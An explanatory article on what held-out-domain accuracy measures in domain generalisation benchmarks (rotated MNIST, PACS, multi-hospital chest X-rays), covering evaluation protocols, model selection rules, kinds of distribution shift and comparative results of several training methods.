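# What held-out-domain accuracy measures on rotated MNIST, PACS and multi-hospital chest X-rays

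## What testing on a held-out domain means

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a classifier on data from several sources so that it also works on data from a source not used in training. To measure progress, researchers gather labelled images from several sources, train the classifier on all but one, and score it on the one they held out. Three common families of benchmark use handwritten digits rotated to different angles (rotated MNIST); photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object (PACS); and chest X-rays from different hospitals.

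The hospital X-rays show most clearly why held-out-domain tests are useful. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on X-rays pooled from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the two training hospitals but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, the Indiana University network. One likely reason is that pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. A network that could merely tell Mount Sinai images from NIH images could therefore guess the diagnosis well at the training hospitals, but this would not help it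 tell which Indiana patients had pneumonia.

A domain is a source or condition of data with its own distribution of inputs and labels, such as a hospital, a drawing style or a rotation angle. Here, Mount Sinai and the NIH are the source domains, which supply the labelled training data, and Indiana is the target domain, or held-out domain, which is not used in training. The look of a Mount Sinai image is a possible shortcut, or spurious feature, which is a feature that predicts the label in the source domains but not, or not in the same way, in the target. The training used standard empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the labelled examples from all source domains and looks for the classifier f with the lowest average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. ERM does not use the domain of each example, and it is the baseline that specialised methods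 need to beat.

### No data from the target

*Domain Generalization*, a survey by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), traces the problem to a 2011 paper by Blanchard and colleagues about sorting the cells in patients' blood samples. A classifier trained on past patients did badly on new ones, and collecting training data for every new patient was impractical. Muandet and colleagues (2013) named the problem domain generalization in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, distinguishing it from earlier work in which the learner already had data from the target domain.

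Most of that earlier work belongs to domain adaptation. In its usual form, described in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), the learner receives a labelled sample from the source domain and an unlabelled sample from the target domain. Adaptation would let the pneumonia network's developers train on Indiana's X-rays without the diagnoses, whereas domain generalisation would give them no access to those X-rays.

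Some methods use unlabelled images from the held-out domain after training. Test-time adaptation adjusts a finished model on these images, and marginal transfer gives the classifier a summary of them, as *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) explains. A hospital with undiagnosed X-rays might sensibly use either method, but their scores should be reported separately from those of classifiers that had no images from the held-out domain.

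### Why some assumption is unavoidable

The learner gets a labelled sample from each of K source distributions P₁, …, P_K over pairs of an input x and a label y. It gets no sample from the target distribution P_T, which differs from all the sources. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan et al., 2021) defines the aim as minimizing expected loss on P_T.

Other definitions require more than success on one target. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) aims for the classifier with the smallest worst-case loss over all possible environments, including unobserved ones. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) assumes that domains are drawn at random from a distribution and requires an error of at most τ on all but a small fraction γ of them. It deliberately avoids using average error, because an average of 0.25 could come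 from a classifier that is perfect on three quarters of the domains and wrong on every case in the rest.

Source data alone cannot determine a classifier's accuracy on P_T. For example, hospitals A and B could produce exactly the same X-rays and diagnoses in two possible worlds, while each image from hospital C has opposite labels in the two worlds. The learner receives the same data in both worlds, so it returns the same classifier. If that classifier is 90% accurate at C in one world, it is 10% accurate at C in the other.

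Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, prove a result of this kind for an idealised learner. It receives the correct label for every input in a finite observed region, which grows level by level, and must recover the labelling rule everywhere else. However few candidate rules there are (beyond trivial cases) and however large the observed region is, some split of the inputs into observed and unobserved makes the learner fail for some rule. Exact recovery is a stricter requirement than good accuracy, but Yang and colleagues note that tolerating some error does not by itself remove the difficulty. A guarantee for one split, such as training on short additions and testing on long ones, holds only for that split.

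Every method assumes some link between the sources and the target, and these assumptions vary in strength. The oldest comes from adaptation theory. In the bound that Wang and colleagues quote from Ben-David and colleagues, the target error is at most the sum of the source error, a distance between the two input distributions, and the lowest combined error that any one classifier could reach on both domains. If the hospitals differ a lot, the distance is large and the bound is too loose to guarantee much. Dwork and colleagues assume less about how domains resemble each other. They require only that some single classifier does tolerably on every domain (with an error below 0.3, say) and that the source domains are a random sample of the domains that matter. A finite number of source domains is then enough, and that number grows at most in proportion to the richness of the family of classifiers.

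*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) contains negative results for unrestricted domains and a positive one for linear classifiers on domains with Gaussian structure. In the positive result, the sufficient number of source domains scales with the square of the number of classes divided by the square of the tolerated error. PACS has seven classes and three source domains. With seven classes and a tolerated error of 0.1, the scaling factor is 4,900, before constants and a dimension term. Far fewer domains may be enough, but PACS should not be treated as a random sample of drawing styles large enough for the theory to apply.

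Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that a classifier that is optimal on every domain must be optimal on the source domains, which practitioners can test. They also explain that a handful of domains is not enough to verify the extra conditions that would guarantee success elsewhere, such as source domains that jointly cover every combination of causal and incidental features. Testing on a held-out domain substitutes for this verification by measuring how well the classifier does on one more domain.

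### Leave-one-domain-out evaluation

PACS contains 9,991 images in four domains. *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (2023) uses it to illustrate the standard protocol, which runs like this:

1. Set the sketches aside. Train on the labelled photos, paintings and cartoons, and settle on one model.
2. Score that model on the sketches, without adjusting it to them.
3. Start afresh with the cartoons as the target, then the paintings, then the photos.
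4. Report the four accuracies and their mean.

The mean combines the accuracies of four networks, each trained on a different set of three domains, so it is not the accuracy of any single classifier. Each domain gets a quarter of the weight, however many images it has. Zhou and colleagues note that some benchmarks report accuracy on the worst held-out domain instead.

Not every benchmark tests on each domain in turn. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) keeps a fixed training and test split for several datasets, because changing the split would destroy the shift that the designers built in.

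### Three ways to choose the model

"Settle on one model" hides a hard step. Training yields many candidates, which differ in their hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, fixed before training) and in the checkpoint, the point in training at which someone saved the network. In ordinary supervised learning one takes the candidate that does best on held-back data from the test distribution. Here no such data are available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which introduced the DomainBed test software, argue that a domain generalisation algorithm without a selection rule is incomplete, and they separate three rules:

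- Source validation keeps back part of the labelled data of each source domain, pools those parts and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. It assumes that the target data resemble the source data.
- Leave-one-domain-out selection trains, for each candidate setting, one model per source domain with that domain left out, averages the models' accuracies on the domains they missed, and retrains the best setting on all the source domains. It assumes that source and target domains come from one common distribution over domains.
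- Oracle selection picks the model that does best on labelled data from the target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark, and they cap it at 20 queries per algorithm, one for each hyperparameter setting.

The phrase "leave-one-domain-out" names both a way of testing and a way of selecting models, and Zhou and colleagues use it for both within a single section. When sketches are the target domain in PACS, leave-one-domain-out evaluation holds out the sketches. Selection, if it follows the same rule, uses only photos, paintings and cartoons, training each candidate setting on two of them and scoring it on the third, for all three combinations. Comparing 20 settings this way takes 60 networks for one target domain, each trained on two domains, whereas the final model is trained on three. A paper can use leave-one-domain-out for evaluation but not for selection.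 Ye and colleagues, for instance, test on each PACS domain in turn but choose their models by source validation.

### Two kinds of shift

A target domain can differ from the source domains in two ways, which Ye and colleagues call diversity shift and correlation shift. In diversity shift, the inputs look new but the relation between the object and its label stays the same. For example, a sketch of a dog looks unlike any photo of a dog, but its label is still "dog". In correlation shift, a familiar feature changes its relation to the label. Their example is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, in which colour strongly predicts the label during training but the correlation reverses in the test.

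They also give a formula for each kind. Let p and q be the training and test distributions, and let z range over the features that do not cause the label. Diversity shift is ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz over the features that occur in only one of the two distributions. Correlation shift is ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz over the features that occur in both. The sum measures how much the label's probabilities, given the feature, differ between training and test, and the square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1.

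Ye and colleagues estimated diversity shift and correlation shift in existing datasets and found that most had mainly one kind, which for PACS was diversity shift. Most of the algorithms they tried beat ERM on at most one of the two groups of datasets, so a good average on PACS is weak evidence about whether an algorithm avoids shortcuts.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) explains the second kind causally, as the result of a hidden variable that affects both a feature and the label. In the pneumonia case, the hidden variable would be the hospital, which affects both how an image looks and how likely the patient is to have pneumonia. Indiana probably also adds some diversity shift, since its images come from other departments and machines.

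A learner has some chance of spotting a shortcut if the shortcut's strength varies between source domains. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine photos of cows taken in green pasture 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. The difference shows that the background is unreliable, but ERM pools the two sets and loses this information. If the figure were 90% in both, comparing the environments would not show that the background is unreliable.

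### The training methods

A few methods besides ERM recur in the experiments, and each is a bet on what stays the same between domains.

- IRM (invariant risk minimisation), from Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for features on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every source domain.
- CORAL, from Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, adds a penalty for differences between domains in the covariances of the network's features.
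- GroupDRO, from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimises the loss of the worst-off group of training examples in place of the average; in domain generalisation the groups are the source domains.
- DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), from Ganin and colleagues, trains the features so that a second classifier cannot tell which domain an image came from.
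- Matching methods pull together the features of images from different domains that show the same underlying object; MatchDG, from Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, learns which images to pair when nobody has recorded the pairs.

CORAL and DANN began as adaptation methods that aligned labelled source data with unlabelled target data. In domain generalisation they can only align the source domains with one another.

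Mahajan and colleagues give a small example in which that alignment succeeds completely on the source domains but the classifier still makes many errors on the target. An input has two coordinates, x₁ = c + a and x₂ = a, where c decides the label (positive when c is at least 0) and a is an offset that depends on the domain. The offset is 1 in the first source domain and 2 in the second. They choose the ranges of c so that, within each class, x₁ has the same distribution in both source domains, between 2 and 4 for positives and between −1 and 1 for negatives. A classifier that predicts "positive" when x₁ is at least 1.5 is then always right on both sources, and its feature is independent of the domain given the class. In the target the offset is 0 and the positives lie between 0 and 2, so the classifier misses three quarters of them and its overall accuracy is 62.5%. Classifying by whether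 x₁ − x₂ is at least 0 would have given 100%.

Neither selection rule that relies on source data would detect the classifier's fault. The classifier makes no errors on held-back source data, and a threshold that separates the classes in one source domain also separates them in the other.

Mahajan and colleagues tested MatchDG on rotated MNIST, PACS and chest X-rays from three sources, which is one reason these datasets often appear together. For the X-rays, they created a shortcut by shifting the images of healthy patients downwards in the source domains only. They selected models using only source data, except in one PACS comparison, where they also reported results with target-domain validation because the selection procedure for two of the strongest competing methods was undisclosed.

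## Rotated MNIST: digits at unseen angles

Rotated MNIST is the most artificial of the three benchmarks and the easiest to understand, because its domains differ only in the angle of the images. Ghifary, Kleijn and colleagues (2015), in *Domain Generalization for Object Recognition with Multi-task Autoencoders*, built it from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They picked 1,000 images at random, 100 of each digit, and shrank them to 16 × 16 pixels to save computation. These images form the 0° domain, and the same images rotated anticlockwise by 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75° form five more. Each handwritten digit therefore appears once in every domain, with the same label.

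Ghifary and colleagues point out in a footnote that 0° is only nominal, because MNIST's digits already vary in appearance. People slant their writing, so a 1 that leans to the right, turned 15° anticlockwise, may look just like an upright 1 from the 0° domain. Neighbouring domains therefore probably overlap a little, and a held-out angle is not entirely new to a network that has trained on the angles on either side of it.

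Ghifary and colleagues wanted matching copies of each digit to train their multi-task autoencoder, a small network that takes a digit at one angle and learns to redraw it at every source angle. This training should make the network's internal features capture the digit and not the tilt. A linear classifier then uses those features to identify the digit. In leave-one-domain-out evaluation, the better of two variants averaged 87.6% accuracy, while the same kind of classifier averaged 63.7% on raw pixels.

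The better variant scored 93.4% at 30° and 94.2% at 60° but only 78.6% at 45°, lower than at either end of the range (82.5% at 0° and 80.5% at 75°). Ghifary and colleagues found that 4s, 6s and 9s caused most of the errors, with the classifier typically taking a 4 for a 9, a 6 for a 4 and a 9 for an 8. They suspected that the geometry of the digits was the cause. Newer networks show no such dip. With ordinary ERM, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached 99.1% at 45°, their best angle, so the difficulty at 45° was specific to the earlier models and their data.

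### Three versions of the data

Later researchers kept the six angles or added a seventh, but changed which digits appear at each angle. Mahajan and colleagues tested their matching methods on all three versions below. They took the version with 0° and 90° as targets from a 2020 paper by Piratla and colleagues.

| Version | Digits | Target | Do the target's digits also appear in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
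| Original | The same 1,000 at each of six angles | Each angle from 0° to 75° in turn | Yes |
| DomainBed | All 70,000, divided evenly among six angles (about 11,700 each) | Each angle from 0° to 75° in turn | No |
| Outer angles | 2,000 training images at each source angle | 0° and 90° together, with 15° to 75° as sources | No |

The last column matters most. If 45° is the target in the original version, the network has already trained on every test drawing, correctly labelled, at 30° and 60°. It can succeed by recognising drawings it has memorised, even if it can't read a new person's handwriting. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard this as leaking test data, so each digit in DomainBed appears at only one angle. They also object that 1,000 digits is an artificially small training set when MNIST has 70,000.

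The size of the leak is hard to establish because the versions also differ in other ways, but the scores of DIVA, a 2019 autoencoder that keeps class and domain information in separate parts of its features, give a hint. DIVA averages 97.2% both on the version with 1,000 shared digits, as listed by Mahajan and colleagues, and on the full data, in the conference version of the paper by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. With shared digits, it averages 99.2% on the four inner angles (15° to 60°) and about 93.3% on 0° and 75°. On the full data, it averages 98.4% and 94.9%. DIVA did better on the inner angles with far fewer different drawings to learn from, as one would expect if it benefited from having seen the test drawings at angles on both sides. More data may explain its better scores on 0° and 75° with the full data.

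The choice of version can also reverse a comparison. On the shared digits, with a small network, MatchDG averaged 97.4% and ERM 94.1%. On the DomainBed version, with a different network, MatchDG averaged 97.6% and ERM 98.0%. One plausible reason is that no drawing appears at two angles in the DomainBed version, so there are no true pairs for MatchDG to find.

### What the mean is made of

In DomainBed's first version, ERM with source validation has these accuracies on the six held-out angles:

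| Target | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 95.6 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 96.7 |

They add up to 588.3, so the mean is 98.05, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report as 98.0.

When the target is 15°, 30°, 45° or 60°, the source domains include angles on both sides of it, so the network has to interpolate, and accuracy averages 99.0%. When the target is 0° or 75°, every source angle lies on one side, so the network has to extrapolate, and the average is 96.15%. The mean over all six targets is (4 × 99.0 + 2 × 96.15) / 6 = 98.05%, with two thirds of the weight on interpolation.

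The network gets 1.0% of images wrong on the inner angles and 3.85% on the outer ones, so the two outer angles account for about two thirds of all the errors. A method that improved accuracy on both outer angles by a full percentage point would raise the average accuracy across all the angles by only a third of a point. For anyone who needs a classifier for tilts beyond the training range, the 96% accuracy on the outer angles is the more relevant figure, though it only covers tilts 15° past the nearest training angle.

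### Taking source angles away

Mahajan and colleagues widened the gap between training and test angles by removing angles from the training data, starting with the outermost, while still testing on 0° and 90°. They trained ResNet-18s, a common type of image-recognition network, from scratch and averaged the results over three runs.

| Source angles | Distance from 0° and from 90° to the nearest source | ERM | MatchDG | Matched-digit oracle |
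|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° | 15° and 15° | 93.0 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| 30°, 45°, 60° | 30° and 30° | 76.2 | 83.6 | 89.7 |
| 30°, 45° | 30° and 45° | 59.7 | 69.7 | 80.4 |

ERM loses a third of its accuracy although the test images stay the same. "Accuracy on an unseen angle" can therefore be 93% or 60% for the same training method and dataset, depending on how far away the seen angles are. In the same experiment on Fashion-MNIST, which has images of clothing instead of digits, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 36.1% and then to 26.1%.

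Going from five source angles to two increases the distance to the target, but it also shrinks the training set from 10,000 images to 4,000, at 2,000 images per angle, and gives the network fewer examples of how rotation changes a digit. The variety of handwriting should stay about the same, since the source angles in this version are copies of the same drawings. The table doesn't separate these effects, but the drop in accuracy is too steep for a smaller training set alone to explain. The original benchmark had only 5,000 training images for each target, and ERM still scored 88.2% at 0° and 85.6% at 75°.

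The matched-digit oracle uses the same kind of matching penalty as MatchDG, but Mahajan and colleagues give it the true pairs, whereas MatchDG has to estimate them. The oracle gets no data from the target domain and is unrelated to oracle selection. MatchDG first pairs images of the same class at random. It then trains a network to give paired images similar features and images of different classes dissimilar ones, and re-pairs each image with its nearest neighbour of the same class in another domain. After several rounds of training and re-pairing, it trains a new network from scratch with the penalty applied to the final pairs.

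With all five source angles, 28.9% of MatchDG's pairs showed the same drawing, compared with 15.8% of pairs based on the features of an ERM network. When Mahajan and colleagues set the share of true pairs themselves, accuracy on 0° and 90° rose with it, from 93.4% with random pairs to 93.8%, 94.0% and 94.7% with a quarter, a half and three quarters correct, and to 96.0% with all correct.

The methods differ more when the extrapolation is harder. MatchDG leads ERM by 2.1 points with five source angles, 7.4 with three and 10.0 with two, and the oracle's lead over ERM grows from 3.0 points to 20.7. The standard deviations between runs also grow, from a few tenths of a point to between one and two points, but much more slowly than the gaps. IRM, however, stays within about half a point of ERM in all three settings (92.8%, 75.7% and 59.5%).

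### The ceiling

Algorithms differ very little in accuracy on the standard version. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran ERM and eight other algorithms under the same conditions, and with source validation all nine had mean accuracies between 97.9% and 98.1%. Each test angle has about 9,300 images, so a gap of 0.2 points is about 19 images per angle.

All nine algorithms scored between 98.8% and 99.1% on the inner angles. Scores varied more at the ends, from 95.6% to 96.6% at 0° and from 95.5% to 96.9% at 75°. MMD, which like CORAL matches the distribution of features across domains, led at 0° with 96.6%, but its 96.2% at 75° was below ERM's 96.7%. GroupDRO led at 75° and was in the middle at 0°. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reran the study for the conference version, ERM's score rose by 0.3 points at 0° and fell by 0.3 points at 75°, while its mean stayed at 98.0%.

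A tie like this could mean that the algorithms are equally good or that the test is too easy to tell them apart. The first explanation holds up for IRM, which also tied with ERM when Mahajan and colleagues made the task much harder. The second is more likely for matching methods, though the harder task also gave them repeated drawings to match.

Published mean accuracy rose from 87.6% for the 2015 autoencoder to 89.1% in 2017, 95.3% in 2018 and 97.2% for DIVA in 2019. Part of this rise must have come from better implementation and training rather than progress in domain generalisation, because Mahajan and colleagues got 94.1% from plain ERM on the 2017 setup, higher than several of the specialised methods from those years achieved.

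### Why nobody may rotate the training images

An easy way to do well on rotated MNIST is data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images as well as the originals. The obvious alteration here is to rotate the images by random amounts. If the held-out domain is 0°, turning the 15° images back by 15° produces upright digits, so the training set effectively includes the held-out domain. With enough random rotation, the network would train on images at every angle in the test and would no longer have to generalise to an unseen one.

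Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore use no augmentation on the MNIST datasets. They reason that the designers of a synthetic benchmark know in advance which features will carry over, so relying too much on that knowledge defeats the benchmark's purpose. On PACS and other datasets with natural differences between domains, they allow random crops, flips, colour changes and greyscale copies, because nobody knows exactly what separates a painting from a photo and a sensible guess is fair.

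The rule makes sense for comparing algorithms, but it limits what the scores mean in practice, because an engineer who expected tilted images would solve the problem by rotating the training data. The benchmark measures how well a method copes when its user does not know the test images will be tilted, or has agreed not to use that fact.

Full invariance to rotation would be the wrong goal, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question whether any features can ignore rotation entirely and still distinguish the digits. The benchmark covers only 75° or 90° of rotation, so a classifier needs to tolerate only that range.

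### Undoing known angles

Even a perfect score on the source angles, with perfectly matched features, would not show that a network has learnt to handle rotation. Mahajan and colleagues raise this about their own method, which penalises the sum of the distances between the features of the same object in different domains, Σ dist(Φ(x), Φ(x′)), where Φ is the part of the network that computes the features. They prove that, given enough data, driving this sum to zero while also fitting the labels yields the right classifier, but the proof requires the domain to affect objects with some randomness. The theorem does not apply to rotated MNIST, because every digit in a domain is turned by exactly the same angle.

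Their example has two source domains, one at 0° and the other at some angle α. The network could learn to do this:

1. Work out from the image whether the digit is upright or tilted by α.
2. If it is tilted, turn it back by α.
3. Compute the features of the upright digit.

Both copies of every drawing then get identical features, the penalty is zero, and the classifier can be right on every source image. But the network has learned to correct only a tilt of α, not rotation in general. If it applies the same correction to a digit tilted by 2α, it will classify an image that is still α away from upright. Source validation would not reveal the fault, because held-back source images come only at 0° and α.

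Mahajan and colleagues conjecture that networks rarely learn a separate correction for each source angle when there are many angles. Separate corrections for five angles take up more of the network than one set of features that works for all of them, and training methods that penalise large weights favour the simpler solution. The oracle, which was given all the true pairs, scored 96.0% with five source angles and 80.4% with two, which fits the conjecture. This support is only indirect, because a network that had learnt something general about small rotations could also fail at 45° beyond its training range.

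### A test with a known cause

Rotated MNIST still gives researchers control over the shift between domains. If a classifier trained on 30° and 45° fails at 90°, the cause is the rotation, and researchers can vary its size. When a classifier trained on photos and paintings fails on sketches, the cause could be texture, colour, line thickness, the choice of subjects or several of these together. However, rotated MNIST contains only diversity shift. Its designers gave every angle the same mix of classes, so the angle carries no information about the label, and a good score is no evidence that a method avoids shortcuts.

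Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, leave rotated MNIST out of their main comparison, which covers PACS and three other image datasets. They build a variant, Rotated-Colored MNIST, only as a diagnostic. Each domain combines a rotation angle, in steps of 45°, with a colour that predicts the label to a chosen degree. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and a random quarter of the labels are wrong. In the target domain, the digits are upright and colour is unrelated to the label.

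They tested whether forcing features to match across all source domains does harm when the domains are many and varied. They raised the number of source domains from 3 to 17 but kept the total number of training images fixed, so training-set size did not change as it did in the experiment with fewer source angles. They used CORAL to match the features, with five penalty strengths. With the weakest penalty, accuracy peaked at 72.0% and fell to 69.4% by 17 domains. With the strongest, it peaked at 67.7% and fell to 59.8%. The harm grew with the strength of the penalty, as they had predicted.

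Nguyen and colleagues' own method, which aligns features only within learned groups of domains, peaked at 75.3% accuracy and ended at 73.5%. Because a quarter of the labels were wrong at random and colour was uninformative, a network that read every digit correctly would score about 75%. The method had essentially reached the maximum at its peak, which we know only because they set the noise themselves.

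## PACS: photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches

PACS lacks the control that rotated MNIST offers, but the differences between its domains already existed. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) built it for *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* because they thought existing benchmarks were too easy. The main one, VLCS, combined four collections of ordinary photos that differed mostly in how their makers had gathered them. A network pretrained on other photos and fine-tuned on the pooled source data (in effect ERM) scored 72.0% on VLCS, compared with 68.6% for the best earlier specialised method.

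To get a larger shift, Li and colleagues looked for object classes that appear in different styles across several existing collections. They took photos from Caltech256, Sketchy and Google Images, sketches from Sketchy and TU-Berlin, and paintings and cartoons from Google Images. The seven classes common to all of these are dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. PACS contains 9,991 images, made up of 1,670 photos, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches.

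"Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization" compared the shift in PACS with that in VLCS in two ways. The first was to run every image through a pretrained network, average the features within each domain and rescale each average into a probability distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between source and target domains, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, was clearly higher for PACS. This measure is crude because an average leaves out how the images vary within a style and ignores their labels.

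Li and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a network loses when it trains on the other three domains instead of the domain it is tested on. The average loss was 20.2 percentage points on PACS and 10.0 on VLCS. If training on the target domain gives the best achievable score, as they assume, a domain generalisation method has about twice as much room to improve accuracy on PACS as on VLCS.

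### Which style is held out

Accuracy on PACS depends heavily on the held-out style. The table shows ERM scores for AlexNet, the 2012 network that Li and colleagues used, and for ResNet-50, a newer, deeper network that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used in DomainBed.

| Held-out style | Images | AlexNet (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 1,670 | 87.7 | 97.8 |
| Art painting | 2,048 | 63.3 | 88.1 |
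| Cartoon | 2,344 | 63.1 | 78.0 |
| Sketch | 3,929 | 54.1 | 79.1 |
| Mean of the four | | 67.1 | 85.7 |

With ResNet-50, the error rate is 2.2% on photos and 22.0% on cartoons. Photos are easy partly because both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. Li and colleagues call photos the least useful target because photos are already abundant.

The hardest style also depends on the network and its training. AlexNet's accuracy was nine points lower on sketches than on cartoons, but ResNet-50's was slightly higher on sketches. Sivaprasad, Goindani and colleagues (2021) found in *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks* that data augmentation raised Inception-ResNet's accuracy from 81.4% to 87.4% on sketches but lowered it from 96.1% to 95.1% on photos.

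Including photos in the average can change which method scores higher. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a kernel method from Muandet and colleagues' 2013 paper averaged 68.0%, about a point more than AlexNet with ERM. It scored 91.8% on photos. Without photos, the kernel method averages 60.1% and AlexNet 60.2%.

### Weighting the average

The mean of 85.7% gives each style a quarter of the weight, although there are more than twice as many sketches as photos. Weighting by images gives

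(1,670 × 97.8 + 2,048 × 88.1 + 2,344 × 78.0 + 3,929 × 79.1) / 9,991 = 83.8%,

about two points lower. Sketches account for about half of all the errors but only a quarter of the published mean.

Equal weights suit a question about styles, and image weights suit a question about the PACS images themselves. PACS contains many sketches because sketch collections already existed, so its proportions are weak evidence of the mix of images a classifier would be used on. For someone who expects mostly cartoons, the 78.0% on cartoons is more relevant than either average.

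### What the scores imply for a fifth style

The 85.7% average is only a rough estimate of accuracy on a new style. The four ResNet-50 scores have a standard deviation of 9.2 points, so if the four styles were a random sample from some population of styles, the standard error of their mean would be 9.2 / √4 = 4.6 points. With only four values, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors, or about 15 points, on each side of the mean, from 71% to just over 100%. The impossible upper limit shows how rough the calculation is with so few styles.

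That interval is for the average accuracy over all styles. The interval for one new style extends about 33 points on each side, so even 55% accuracy would be unsurprising.

Comparing two methods on the same styles removes some of this variation, but not enough to be decisive. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared their ERM scores with the best earlier published result, from Asadi and colleagues in 2019. ERM was 5.1 points better on art, 1.0 on photos and 0.5 on sketches, but 1.4 points worse on cartoons. Its average lead was 1.3 points, with an interval of about ±4.4 points. Four styles are too few to establish that ERM would also lead on most others, even before allowing for chance differences between training runs.

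The styles are not a random sample, however. Li and colleagues chose styles that were very different from one another, from photos, the least abstract, to sketches, the most abstract, and they needed to find the same seven classes in each. There is no list of all styles to sample from. The four scores are also not independent, because any two of the networks share two of their three source styles.

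The calculation is therefore only an illustration, and the true uncertainty could be smaller or larger. Charcoal drawings may be close enough to the PACS sketches to cause little difficulty, while mosaics or children's crayon drawings could be harder than anything in the dataset. A claim about a fifth style needs a reason to think that the style resembles the sources in the features the network uses. Someone who needed a network for a fifth style would also train it on all four existing ones, but leave-one-domain-out evaluation only tests networks trained on three.

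### Two styles for training, two for testing

Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, trained on two PACS styles and tested on the other two, for all six possible pairs. Their method divides a network's features into segments. It keeps the segments that are enough for a correct prediction on their own and that tend to make the prediction wrong when replaced, then trains a new classifier on them. MMD matches the distribution of features across the source domains, as it does on rotated MNIST.

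| Training styles | Test styles | ERM (%) | MMD (%) | Cheng and Li's method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art, sketch | Cartoon, photo | 90.7 | 89.7 | 96.4 |
| Art, cartoon | Photo, sketch | 86.8 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| Cartoon, sketch | Art, photo | 84.8 | 74.2 | 88.9 |
| Cartoon, photo | Art, sketch | 83.5 | 86.9 | 89.9 |
| Photo, sketch | Art, cartoon | 83.0 | 85.5 | 94.9 |
| Art, photo | Cartoon, sketch | 72.3 | 74.2 | 86.9 |
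| Mean | | 83.5 | 83.9 | 91.4 |

ERM scores 18 points higher on its best pair than on its worst. MMD and ERM have almost the same mean, but MMD is 5.8 points ahead on one split and 10.6 behind on another. A paper that reported only one of these splits could make either method look clearly better, depending on the split.

The worst result fits the idea of extrapolation from rotated MNIST, because the network trains on the two most detailed styles and is tested on the two most abstract. The idea does not explain the other results. If styles lay along a line from photo to art to cartoon to sketch, training on photos and sketches and testing on the two styles between them would be the easiest split, but it ranks fifth of six. Styles differ in several ways at once, and a single scale of abstraction does not capture how those differences affect a network.

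Cheng and Li's method has the highest mean accuracy, and its biggest gain over ERM is on the hardest split. MMD beats it when the sources are art and cartoons, although Cheng and Li say their method is best on every split. The table does not show how much the scores vary between runs. These means are not comparable with DomainBed's 85.7%, because the experiments used different training set-ups.

### A single training style

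Training on one style and testing on the other three is harder still. *PAPT++* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists ERM scores for ResNet-50 in this setting. Average accuracy on the three unseen styles is 79.9% when the network trains on art or cartoons, 59.6% when it trains on sketches and 48.1% when it trains on photos. The mean across the four training styles is 66.9%.

Photos are thus the easiest style to recognise but the worst to train on. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since a network trained on photos is never tested on them. But this cannot explain all of it, because even if the network trained on art got every photo right, it would still have to average about 70% on cartoons and sketches to reach 79.9% overall.

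Xu and colleagues' method raises the mean to 79.4%. It uses a pretrained image generator to make new training pictures that are difficult for the current classifier but still recognisable as members of their class. Compared with ERM, it gains 26 points when photos are the source and 22 when sketches are, but does slightly worse when art is. The generator learned from a huge variety of pictures, so the method has access to much more visual information than the single labelled style provides.

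### Hiding a different style for each class

For each of the seven classes, Sivaprasad and colleagues picked one style at random and held out the images in that style for testing. A network might train on photos, cartoons and sketches of dogs and be tested on paintings of dogs, while for guitars the held-out style might be sketches. There are 4⁷ = 16,384 such splits. Nearly all of them include all four styles in the training data, so one might expect this test to be easier than leaving out a whole style.

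Inception-ResNet with ERM averaged 89.1% when a whole style was held out, but 79.6% on a class-wise split. Four other class-wise splits gave between 78.8% and 79.4%, so the first was not an unlucky split. The 89.1% comes from oracle selection. When Sivaprasad and colleagues instead chose models by validation on source data, accuracy averaged 86.6% with a whole style held out and 79.1% on the class-wise split, a gap of 7.5 points.

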